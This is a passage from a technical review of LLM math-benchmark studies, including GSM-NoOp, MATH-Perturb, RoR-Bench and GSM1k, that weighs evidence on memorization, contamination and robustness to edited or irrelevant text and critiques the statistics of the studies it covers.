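The re-test is good evidence that ambiguous clauses can produce a drop as large as the one the Apple team found. It is weaker evidence that ambiguity caused the Apple team's drop, because nobody outside the team can check how many of the original clauses were ambiguous. The testers had Claude write the new clauses, guided by the kiwi, inflation and donation examples, which show the style of the originals. The two sets of clauses may still differ, even though the drops were similar.

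The audit also relied on language models, which often disagreed. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the clauses and Claude Opus kept 36%. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.32, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The drops were indistinguishable from zero with either model's selection, so the main result does not depend on which model's selection is used.

A more serious problem is that the audit may have removed difficult clauses along with ambiguous ones. An irrelevant clause is a good test only if it is tempting to use, but GPT-5.5, which judged the clauses, is more likely to label a tempting clause ambiguous. It may therefore have rejected the clauses that would mislead a language model. One clause that passed, that four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls, is easy to ignore in a question about how many children there are. Human judges could help to distinguish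 difficult clauses from ambiguous ones, for example by solving the questions without knowing which clauses were added.

The audited set is also small. At 95% accuracy, the standard error of a score on 117 questions is two points, so a real drop of three or four points could easily go undetected in the re-test, though a drop of 30 could not.

### Length, numbers and meaning

An irrelevant clause also makes the question longer and usually adds a number, and either change could lower a model's score regardless of what the clause means. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates these effects. Its version of GSM-NoOp uses clauses that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote to sound like a natural part of the story. A matching set, GSM-Filler, uses clauses with the same length and numbers but a different meaning. Another set replaces the numbers in the filler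 clauses with words such as "some."

Filler clauses with numbers lowered accuracy by 5.2 points when the models wrote out their steps, about half as much as the GSM-NoOp clauses did. When the models gave only an answer, the drop was 6.7 points, about two thirds as much as with the GSM-NoOp clauses. Filler without numbers had no detectable effect, so the extra length does not seem to matter. An unneeded number lowers accuracy somewhat even in a clause that gives little reason to use it, and the rest of the GSM-NoOp drop depends on what the clause means.

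A reasonable reading of the question doesn't easily explain the effect of numbers in filler clauses. But that effect is much smaller than most of the drops in the Apple study, and ambiguity could still explain a good part of the rest of those drops.

### Graded changes to the same 100 questions

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) changed the 100 GSM8K questions behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways, at up to five levels of severity. A language model wrote 5,673 changed questions, and 4,473 passed automatic checks. When a change added irrelevant sentences, another model had to confirm that they were irrelevant and that the original question still followed from the text.

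The main measure, stability, is accuracy with more weight on questions whose text changed more. The first row of this table gives ordinary accuracy on the unchanged questions, and the others give stability:

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Rewording | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Misspellings and other noise | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
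| Formatting | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 73.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Extra background text | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

Only GPT-4o-mini had serious trouble with irrelevant sentences. Golsefid counts a model as collapsed when its accuracy falls below 80% of its score on the unchanged questions. GPT-4o-mini collapsed at the mildest level of irrelevant sentences, and the other three models did not collapse at any level. Phi-4-mini was the weakest model on the unchanged questions but lost no accuracy when irrelevant sentences were added, so a model's general ability does not determine how easily they mislead it.

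The seventh change made the questions unanswerable, and the correct response was to say so. The models did this for 92% to 95% of questions that lacked essential information. But when a question contained an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini pointed this out only 7% to 8% of the time and usually calculated an answer anyway. Although these models ignored irrelevant sentences well, this behavior resembles the Apple team's description of models turning statements into operations.

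The results are not directly comparable with those from GSM-NoOp, because Golsefid used no worked examples and severity measures how much of the text changed rather than how likely the new sentences are to mislead a model. A long sentence with no numbers may be much easier to ignore than GSM-NoOp's remark that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. Language models also did much of the checking, as in the re-test, and Golsefid acknowledges that these models may have made systematic errors.

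Golsefid kept the original numbers, so a memorized answer would still be right. This difference matters more for a study of contamination, because the high scores could reflect memorization as well as an ability to ignore distractions.

The Apple team added clauses only to variants, and Golsefid added them only to originals. Adding the same irrelevant clauses to both, and testing the same model on both with the same prompt, could make memorization easier to detect. Suppose a model recalls the answers to 20% of the originals and solves 95% of the questions it can't recall. By the formula m(1 − s), it scores 0.20 × 0.05, or one percentage point, higher on the originals than on the variants, which is too small a gap to detect with 100 questions. If the clauses reduce the 95% to 65% and the model still recognizes the originals, the gap grows to 0.20 × 0.35, or seven points.

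## Rewording that keeps the answer and small edits that change it

A model that has memorized a question may recognize it by its wording. If a researcher rewords the question but keeps the answer, the model may no longer recognize it and may answer incorrectly. If the researcher instead makes a small edit that changes the correct answer, the model may still recognize the question and give the old answer.

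When an edit changes the correct answer, a model giving the original answer is better evidence of recall than a lower score. Harder wording, larger numbers and faulty variants all lower scores, but they rarely lead a model to the original question's exact answer.

### One problem, several edits

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, illustrate the difference with a school problem. A boat sails at 15 km/h in still water. It travels downstream from A to B in 8 hours, and the current flows at 3 km/h. How long does the return trip take? The boat covers 18 × 8 = 144 km on the way down and returns at 12 km/h, so the answer is 12 hours.

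If the boat drifts from A to B instead, it moves only as fast as the current and covers 24 km. The return trip then takes 2 hours. These are the answers that each way of responding predicts:

| Version | Answer recall | Solution-pattern recall | Solving the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Reworded, same facts | 12, if the model recognizes the question | 12, if the model recognizes the type | 12 |
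| 10 hours instead of 8 | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| "Drifts" instead of "travels" | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| Both edits | 12 | 15 | 2.5 |

Only the combined edit leads to three different answers.

Rewording is a weak test for strong models. Suppose a model has stored the answers to 20% of a benchmark, still recalls four fifths of them after the questions are edited, and solves 95% of the questions for which it recalls no answer. Rewording then removes the benefit of recall on 4% of the benchmark, and the score falls by m(1 − s) = 0.04 × 0.05, or 0.2 points. If the model always gives the answer it recalls, edits that change the correct answers make it give the old answer on 16% of the benchmark. But a model may also work through an edited question instead of giving the answer it recalls, so a lack of old answers doesn't rule out recall.

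Giving the old answer also doesn't prove recall. A model that has never seen the boat problem but overlooks the word "drifts" will also answer 12. With number edits, a wrong guess can match the old answer by chance. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by using a second, unpublished edit. When the trip takes 10 hours, a model with no memory of the original 8-hour problem should answer 12, the original answer, about as often as 18, the answer for a 12-hour trip.

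### Rewording GSM8K

Plain rewording has little effect on fairly recent models. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models and settings, including GPT-5, GPT-5.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on paraphrased GSM8K questions. Score changes ranged from a gain of 1.0 points to a loss of 2.5, with an average loss of 1.2. GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort lost 0.1 points.

Differences this small are uncertain. The paper also gives each loss as a percentage of the original score, and for most models this percentage is smaller than the loss in points. That is impossible if both figures come from the same scores, because no original score can exceed 100%.

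Singh and colleagues' main benchmark, GSM8K-SEM, changes the story as well as the wording. Language models rewrite each question but keep the calculation and the answer. For example, a plague that infects people might become a rumor that spreads. All 14 models and settings did worse on these questions, by 4.0 points on average. Two people checked every rewrite, so faulty questions are unlikely to explain much of the drop.

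However, the researchers also selected the rewrites for difficulty by giving them to three other models and discarding many that all three answered correctly. The original questions did not go through this filter, so some of the drop comes from the selection. With the strictest filter, which removes every rewrite that all three models answered correctly, the average drop across their benchmarks reached about 28% of the original score.

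### The MMLU rewording study

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) found larger effects on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. They had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions from six subjects in two ways. The paraphrases used entirely different wording. The indirect-reference versions described the main people or things by an associated property or event instead of naming them.

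Six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, averaged 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. The drop on the indirect versions was therefore 7.0 points, but it varied greatly by subject:

| Subject | Originals | Indirect versions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 82.3% | 80.2% | 2.1 |
| Mathematics | 41.6% | 36.5% | 5.1 |
| Biology | 79.2% | 70.8% | 8.3 |
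| Computer science | 67.7% | 54.1% | 13.5 |
| Law | 63.5% | 43.7% | 19.8 |
| Ethics | 61.5% | 41.6% | 19.8 |

These drops average 11.5 points, not 7.0, because the subject figures imply an average of 66.0% on the originals. The discrepancy seems to come from the original scores for GPT-4o (58.8%) and GPT-4o-mini (52.9%). The other published accuracies are consistent with a set of 96 questions, 16 per subject, but these two equal 10/17 and 9/17, so they may come from a different set. If the subject figures are right, the two models averaged about 69% on the originals, and the overall drop was 9.5 points on paraphrases and 11.5 on indirect versions. GPT-4o's reported gain of 8.9 points on the paraphrases would then probably be an error.

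DeepSeek-R1's score of 29% on the original questions is also odd, because it is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Reddy and Karmakar attribute the low score to an unusual form of memorization, but a fault in how the software extracted the model's answers is a simpler explanation.

Reddy and Karmakar do not report checking whether the rewrites were as hard as the originals or had the same correct answers. The indirect versions are harder by design. If a history question refers to "the treaty that ended the war between Germany and the Allies" instead of the Treaty of Versailles, the solver has to identify the treaty before answering. The paraphrases don't add this step, so they are the fairer test.

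The law and ethics rewrites may be especially unreliable. In a legal case, one changed word can alter the outcome. The ethics questions ask whether someone's behavior is clearly wrong, which can depend on how the question describes it. With 16 questions per subject, three faulty rewrites that misled all six models would be enough to cause a 19-point drop.

Reddy and Karmakar argue that law and ethics also had high contamination rates in their web search, which covered nine questions from every MMLU subject. But neither Professional Law nor Moral Scenarios, the subjects they reworded, is on their list of the 15 most contaminated. They support the claim with related subjects, such as Professional Accounting and Philosophy. The results suggest that the models are sensitive to wording, but are weak evidence that the models memorized these questions.

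### Replacing a number with an equal expression

*GSM-Identity* (Negi, Puccetti and Esuli, 2026) replaces a number in a GSM8K question with an expression of equal value. In one question, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, or 540 meters in total. One variant replaces a 3 with log(exponential(3)). Another replaces it with 2 + (sec²(74) − tan²(74)), where the part in brackets equals 1. Simpler variants use ordinary arithmetic, such as 3 × (0.5 × 2).

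Solving the question requires simplifying the strange expression first, but a model that recognizes the question could skip that step and give the memorized answer, 540. Recall could therefore help on these variants, and a drop in score may only mean that the model has trouble with the added mathematics.

Negi and colleagues tested ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On GSM-Identity, the mathematics models kept most of their GSM8K accuracy, while the general-purpose models lost considerably more. Negi and colleagues consider the benchmark useful for telling reasoning from memorization, but the mathematics models may do better because they have had more practice with such expressions. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, shows strong signs of having memorized MATH-500 questions, so doing well on GSM-Identity is weak evidence that a model is free of contamination.

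The comparison with people also suggests that the variants are harder. Models with around 7 billion parameters did about as well as the human participants. Models with more than 70 billion were more accurate than people and lost less accuracy when the numbers changed form, which implies that people lost accuracy too.

### Both edits on the same questions

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, made both kinds of edit to the same questions. They had noticed that reasoning models sometimes answer grade-school problems correctly without writing any reasoning. The models might have worked out the answer internally or remembered it.

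The questions came from MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems in English and ten other languages. Liu and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen 2.5 that had been further trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. For each model and language, they kept the questions that the model answered correctly at least once in ten attempts without written reasoning. They then paraphrased each question, and separately changed one number so that the answer should change. These are the results in English, again with ten attempts per question:

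| Model size | Old answer after number edit, no reasoning | Old answer after number edit, with reasoning | Correct after paraphrase, no reasoning | Correct after paraphrase, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31% | 25% | 70% | 100% |
| 14 billion | 27% | 16% | 86% | 100% |
| 32 billion | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized some of the questions but mostly recalculate the answers. The models give the old answer less often when they write out their reasoning, which supports this conclusion.

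The old-answer rates probably overstate recall. Liu and colleagues found that the old answer was still correct after about 10% of the number edits. The ten attempts also inflate the rates, because a question counts if any attempt gives the old answer. If each attempt gives it with probability q, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰. A rate of 32% then requires a q of only about 4%, which a model could reach by guessing small whole numbers, without any recall. The study has no baseline for such guesses.

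The paraphrase results without written reasoning are also hard to interpret. Each model had already answered the selected questions correctly at least once, so chance can only lower its score, as in the MATH() study.

### Edits that make the old method fail

A model that has memorized a solution method can still use it when only the numbers in a problem change, so *MATH-Perturb* also tests edits that make the method fail. Twelve PhD students edited 279 of the hardest MATH problems in two ways. A simple edit keeps the solution method, and a hard edit requires a different one. Both kinds change the answer while altering as little of the text as possible.

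In one original problem, three of ten people around a table are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. Ten of the 120 possible groups are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard edit, the people are chosen in order, and the second must sit next to both the first and the third. Only 20 of the 720 ordered choices qualify, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated this as the original condition and answered 1/12.

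The study tested 18 models, without tools:

| Model | Originals | Simple edits | Hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

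The drops reported in the abstract, 16.5 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini, are relative to the simple edits. Compared with the original questions, the drops are 15.8 and 14.3 points.

The simple edits provide good evidence of recall for one model, MetaMath, an open mathematics model. Of the 279 problems, 164 came from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set. MetaMath's score fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on simple edits of the training problems but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on those of the test problems. Edits that made problems harder could explain this only if almost all of them were in the training problems. Llama 3.1 8B shows a smaller difference, losing 9.8 points on the training problems and gaining 1.7 on the test problems. Developers are free to train on the training problems, but the result shows that the comparison can detect recall.

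The wrong answers help distinguish answer recall from solution-pattern recall. Across all 18 models, about 2% of responses to the simple edits repeated the original answer, compared with 4% for the hard edits. A model that memorized the answer should repeat it after either kind of edit, while one that memorized the solution method should repeat it mainly after hard edits, because the method usually still works after a simple edit. The higher rate on hard edits therefore fits solution-pattern recall better, although hard edits may also be easier to misread.

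Nine of o1-mini's 60 errors on the hard edits repeated the original answer, but none of its 14 errors on the simple edits did. Among the responses that repeated an old answer, the researchers found only one, from Gemma 2 9B, that also repeated the model's earlier response word for word. The other models had usually overlooked or misunderstood the changed condition.

A model can also use the original method without reaching the original answer. The researchers inspected 20 errors and estimated that memorized methods or goals caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. One original problem asks for all integers that satisfy an equation, and its hard edit asks for the smallest. o1-mini solved the new equation correctly but gave both solutions, 10 and 13. It made this mistake in 5 of 20 repeated attempts. Only the original contains the phrase "all integer values", so the model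 may have been recalling that problem, but it may also have been following a habit learned from the many competition problems that ask for every solution.

o1-mini failed 56 hard edits after solving the original or the simple edit. If memorization caused 40% of those failures, it accounts for about 22 problems, or 8 points of the 15.8-point drop. But if the 40% figure comes from 20 of o1-mini's errors, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 65%.

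### Whether a hard edit is just a harder problem

The rest of the drop could come from added difficulty. *MATH-Perturb* says that the hard edits require harder problem-solving skills. Some raise the degree of a polynomial, and others use numbers so large that checking every case is no longer practical. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also says that these edits make the problems more complex to some extent. A model with no memory of the originals would therefore also do worse on the edited problems.

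The simple edits show that a small change in the text doesn't by itself cause a large drop in accuracy for most models, but they cannot control for the difficulty of the new method. Inspecting errors is more useful because researchers can look for signs of the old problem in the model's solution, although this depends on their judgment and on a small number of cases.

The researchers also placed the original problem and its solution in the prompt, which should mostly help if difficulty is the only obstacle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 58.4% to 83.2% on the simple edits, but only from 38.7% to 49.5% on the hard ones. o1-mini's score on the hard edits did not change, because it corrected 24 errors and made 24 new ones. The researchers attribute such new errors to the original solution misleading the model.

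Some of these new errors would probably have occurred without the misleading example, because answers can change between runs. Claude solved the round-table edit in only half of 20 attempts with the same prompt. The study does not report how many answers change when the prompt stays the same. When the prompt instead contained an unrelated solved problem, o1-mini scored 76.0% on the hard edits, slightly less than the 78.5% it scored with the original problem. The original solution therefore does not seem to do more harm than good.

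### Simple questions with one changed condition

A better way to answer the objection is to make the edited question easy. Yan and colleagues did this with RoR-Bench, a Chinese benchmark that includes the boat problem. Its 158 pairs of text questions mostly need only elementary-school mathematics or reasoning. Annotators took familiar puzzles from the internet and changed a condition so that the old method no longer worked. They were not allowed to change only the numbers. One edit makes two cars drive away from each other instead of towards each other, so they never meet.

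| Model | Originals | Edited questions | Edited questions with an instruction to read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.0% | 24.9% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 80.9% | 26.6% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 80.0% | 25.1% | 29.2% |

Added difficulty probably doesn't explain drops this large. The drifting boat question needs no more arithmetic than the original, and the question about the cars needs none. o1 answered 12 hours for the drifting boat, as expected if it were recalling a solution pattern. It also failed when the question said "floating" instead of "drifting," but identified the change when the question used both words.

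A model might also treat the changed word as a typo and answer the original question. Yan and colleagues tested this by telling the models that the questions were correct and should be read literally. This raised o1's score by 11 points but left it far below its score on the original questions. The instruction also made some models too strict. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the unedited questions, for example, fell from 81.9% to 44.4%.

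People fall for trick questions too, so Yan and colleagues also warned the models by showing them five other edited questions with their solutions. o1's score rose to 43.9%, but DeepSeek-R1's rose only to 27.8%. The 32 edited questions that have no solution explain little of o1's drop. Models may be reluctant to say that a question has no solution, and o1 got only 13.8% of these right, but its scores imply that it got only about 34% of the solvable ones right.

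RoR-Bench is therefore good evidence that these models, from 2024 and early 2025, often applied a familiar method without checking that it fitted. The evidence would be stronger if the scores separated answers that were correct for the original question from other wrong answers. The results also don't show benchmark contamination, since the originals are well-known puzzles that a model could learn from ordinary books and websites.

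## New questions written to match an old benchmark: GSM1k

Every rewrite described so far starts from a published question and keeps some of its structure. A model that has memorized the method for Sophie's toys, for example, can apply it to all 100 million versions of the template. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that produces and labels data for AI developers, argued that functional variants cover only a tiny part of the range of possible problems. To avoid this limitation, they had people write an entirely new test, GSM1k, in the style of GSM8K.

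Newly written questions don't pair one-to-one with the originals, so the comparison depends on the two sets being equally hard on average. The team therefore did most of its work on matching the sets.

### How Scale AI built the set

Each annotator saw three GSM8K questions and wrote a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. Annotators were told not to use chatbots, paraphrase the examples or use the same setting twice. Zhang and colleagues requested questions with each number of steps in the same proportions as in GSM8K. They estimated those proportions by counting the marked calculations in GSM8K's published solutions, and they call this count a rough measure of difficulty.

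In one of the new questions, Bernie breaks three guitar strings a week, and each costs $3 to replace. The task is to find how much he spends in a year, which is 3 × 3 × 52 = $468.

The questions then went through three reviews:

1. Annotators with a good record checked that each question was correct, well formatted and at grade-school level.
2. Other annotators solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed.
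3. A separate team at Scale AI audited what was left.

Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed the second review and 1,375 passed the third. The remaining questions tended to have slightly larger answers than those in GSM8K, so the team discarded some until the distributions of answer size were as similar as possible. This reduces the problem with large numbers that affects GSM-Symbolic, although it matches only the final answers, not the numbers in the question text. The final set has 1,205 questions. Payments to annotators totaled about $180,000, or roughly $150 per question.

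### Whether the new questions are equally hard

Zhang and colleagues ran three checks. In the first, 19 crowdworkers saw four GSM8K questions and one from GSM1k and tried to pick the odd one out. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, compared with 20% for guessing. Guessing would produce a difference at least this large about one time in nine, so the result is little evidence that people can tell the two sets apart. This check does not measure whether the two sets are equally hard.

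The second check measured difficulty more directly. Fourteen crowdworkers solved as many questions as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k, with standard deviations of 0.93 and 1.11. The team concluded that GSM1k is about as difficult as GSM8K and perhaps slightly easier. But with so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% fewer questions solved on GSM1k to about 25% more. The check could easily miss a difference in difficulty large enough to lower a model's score by several points.

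For the third check, the team tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two older models whose training data predates GSM8K, and found minimal differences between their scores on the two benchmarks. The GPT-2 result, at least, is weak evidence that the benchmarks are equally hard. Its largest version solved 0.9% of GSM8K and 0.7% of GSM1k, and a model that fails nearly every question would score about the same on both even if one were harder.

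Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, set a stricter standard for such tests. Besides checking difficulty and asking people to tell old questions from new ones, they train a language model to tell them apart and compare the questions' meanings numerically. They report a small but statistically significant difference between GSM8K and the 50 GSM1k questions that Scale AI had printed as examples. Zhang and colleagues later said that their first list of 50 included questions from a non-final version of GSM1k, so the result may not apply to the final version.

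*Excess Separability* (2026) adds that a model's scores on GSM8K and GSM1k could also differ because the model has adapted to GSM8K's surface conventions. It proposes an independent audit of how well superficial features separate the two sets of questions.

The results are better evidence on difficulty than these checks are. If GSM1k were simply harder, models with similar GSM8K scores should lose similar amounts. Llama 2 70B scored 55.2% on GSM8K and lost 0.8 points on GSM1k, while Phi-2 scored 56.6% and lost 6.3 points. These losses differ by only about two standard errors, but several other pairs of models also had similar GSM8K scores and different losses.

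### What the models scored

The final results cover 63 models from 2024 and earlier. Each prompt contained five solved examples from the GSM8K training set, and software graded the answers. These are some of the scores, with gaps calculated before rounding:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
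| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
| Phi-3-medium, 128k version | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0% | 75.5% | 3.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruct | 91.4% | 90.0% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 |

The abstract describes two families, Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models, as overfit at almost every size, meaning that they do better on the public test than on new questions like it. All six Phi models and nine of Mistral's own ten scored lower on GSM1k than on the public test. Most of the Mistral gaps were small, though, and Llama 3 8B's was larger than any of them. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no gap.

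The first version of the paper used 1,250 questions and reported drops of up to 13 points, with a drop of nearly 10 for Phi-3. In the final version, the largest drop is 8.0 points, and no Phi model drops by more than 6.3. Some GSM8K scores also changed between versions, so the new question set may not be the only reason the drops are smaller.

With this many questions, the standard error of a gap is between one and two points for most models, much smaller than in the GSM-Symbolic study. By the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, 17 of the 63 models did significantly worse on GSM1k and two did significantly better. Chance alone would produce one or two in each direction. (The published p-values are one-sided, although the paper describes them as two-sided, so they make a few more of the drops look significant.)

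Some gaps depend heavily on the prompt. When the team repeated the tests with eight worked examples that did not come from GSM8K, Phi-3-medium's gap of 4.4 points disappeared, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 6.2 to 2.3. With the standard prompt, DeepSeek-Math 7B scored only 18.7% on GSM8K and did better on GSM1k, but with the other prompt it scored 76.0% on GSM8K and 6.4 points lower on GSM1k. The answer format had presumably lowered its score with the standard prompt and hidden the gap. Only five models had a significant drop with both prompts: Yi-6B-Chat, Math-Shepherd, Cohere's Command, Xwin-Math-13B and Phi-1.5. Zhang and colleagues are right that the general pattern across families is similar with either prompt, but the gap for any one model is much less certain than it appears in the table.

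Answer formats also explain why Claude 3 Opus appears to score only 80.2% on GSM8K. When people rather than software read the answers, its scores rose to 95.5% on GSM8K and 95.2% on GSM1k, and its apparent advantage on the new questions disappeared.

### Whether the models had seen the test questions

A gap could come from memorized test questions or from some other way of tuning to GSM8K. To distinguish these, Zhang and colleagues measured how much probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test set, since models usually assign more to text they have trained on. For each text they calculated

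(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gives each word fragment based on the fragments before it, and c is the number of characters. Dividing by c makes models comparable even when they split text into fragments of different lengths. A value closer to zero means the model predicted the text better.

Models with higher values tended to have larger gaps, with a Spearman r² of 0.36 in the final abstract. Spearman's coefficient compares the models' rankings on the two measures, and its square is roughly the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for.

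The figure of 0.36 is probably the correlation, not its square. The first version of the paper gave 0.32, called it r² in one place and a rank correlation in another, and reported a p-value of 0.03. A correlation of 0.32 has that p-value with about 45 models, close to the number of open models in the study. If 0.32 were the square, the correlation would be 0.57, and 15 models would be enough to give the same p-value. A correlation of 0.36 means the test-set probabilities account for only about 13% of the variation in the ranking of the gaps.

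This is only weak evidence for the team's claim that some models have partly memorized GSM8K, because a model that has read a lot of school mathematics will also predict the test questions well without having seen them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, treats the result as a reason for concern about exposure in this study, but not as evidence that separates contamination from other explanations.

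Several models also depart from the pattern in ways that matter for the interpretation:

- Mixtral 8x22B assigned the test set the lowest probability of any model, and its instruct version assigned it the highest. Their gaps were nearly the same, at 2.0 and 2.6 points.
- Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but a fairly low probability. Its developers trained it with a second model that scores each step of a solution. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this scoring passed on correct lines of reasoning for GSM8K questions even if the questions themselves were never in the training text.
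- The Llemma models assigned the test set a high probability but had minimal gaps. Their training data is public and contains several GSM8K questions.

So a few leaked questions don't necessarily produce a gap, and a model may have a gap without having been trained on the test questions. The team suggests two other causes: collecting training data that resembles the benchmark, and choosing the version of a model that scores best on it. Choosing the best-scoring version would produce a gap, because that version may have scored best partly by luck, which wouldn't help it on new questions. It is less clear why similar training data would produce one, since it should also improve scores on GSM1k, unless the data is closer to particular GSM8K questions than GSM1k is.

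### Why the strongest models showed no gap

Zhang and colleagues think that the frontier models' ability to solve new questions explains their lack of a gap better than careful handling of data does. Their evidence is Mistral Large, the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting. They think Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone.

The numbers support this argument. By the formula m(1 − s), Mistral Medium's gap of 3.5 points would mean it had memorized about 14% of the test answers. If Mistral Large had memorized the same share, its gap would be about two points, because its accuracy is higher. The measured gap was −0.1, with a standard error of 1.4, so the true gap could be two points. When people extracted the answers, Mistral Large scored 89.2% on GSM8K and 87.5% on GSM1k, a gap of 1.7 points.

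The two instruct versions of Llama 3 show the same pattern. The 8B model's gap implies that it had memorized a fifth of the answers. If the 70B model had memorized the same share, its gap would be 2.0 points, and the actual gap was 1.4. In both families, the larger model could have memorized as much as the smaller one and still appear almost uncontaminated.

The absence of a gap is therefore weak evidence of clean data. If GSM1k is slightly easier than GSM8K, as the team suspects, a real gap of a point or two would be even harder to see. But this doesn't show that the larger models memorized the test. They may have had different training data, and the calculation attributes the smaller models' whole gap to recall.

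Results on another benchmark are evidence against the idea that frontier developers were careful in general. Haimes and colleagues wrote new questions to match part of TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Older models did about equally well on the old and new questions, but GPT-4 scored 11.1 points higher on the old ones. Memorizing questions should help more on TruthfulQA than on GSM8K, even for a strong model, because a model can usually solve a grade-school math problem it hasn't memorized, while facts about popular myths are much harder to derive. The comparison is only suggestive, since OpenAI might also have filtered GSM8K out of its training data more carefully than TruthfulQA.

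### New questions compared with templates

Phi-2 had one of the larger gaps but still solved 50.4% of GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues take scores like this to show that overfit models can still reason. Phi-2's score does show that it wasn't only repeating stored answers, since it had none for these questions.

Solution-pattern recall is harder to rule out. In one GSM8K question, James writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the task is to find how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. A model that has learned to multiply weekly amounts by 52 can use the same method for Bernie's guitar strings. GSM1k has many questions of familiar types because its annotators were imitating GSM8K. A high score shows that a model can solve questions in this style overall, but not whether it works out each solution from the facts or recognizes the type of question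 and applies a method it has learned.

GSM1k can detect some kinds of recall that templates miss. If a model has learned the solution to Sophie's question in particular, new names and numbers may leave that advantage intact, but GSM1k removes it. If memorization caused most of the gap on both tests, the gap on GSM1k should therefore be at least as large as on GSM-Symbolic. Długosz and colleagues reran GSM-Symbolic on several models that also took GSM1k:

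| Model | Gap on GSM1k | Gap on GSM-Symbolic, rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 6.3 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| Phi-3-medium, 128k version | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 7B, instruct | 2.3 | 8.2 |
| Phi-3-mini, 128k version | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The average gap is 3.8 points on GSM1k and 8.0 on GSM-Symbolic. The prompts differed, and the GSM-Symbolic gaps come from only 100 original questions, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, a larger gap on GSM-Symbolic is the opposite of what we would expect from memorization. GSM1k controls for answer size, so the result fits the evidence that GSM-Symbolic's larger numbers make its questions harder. The difference between the two gaps is biggest for Phi-2, which did much better on GSM-Symbolic when Python handled the arithmetic.

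Templates also let researchers compare each variant with its original and see which questions a model solves only in their published form. With GSM1k, researchers can compare only the two averages, and a gap of six points doesn't show which GSM8K questions a model may have memorized. Because templates hold the logic fixed, researchers can change names and numbers separately or measure how consistently a model solves the same problem. Once someone has written a template, each further question takes almost no work to produce.

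Neither design can detect general training on problems in the style of GSM8K, because such training raises scores on the old questions, the template variants and GSM1k alike.

### Release and later scores

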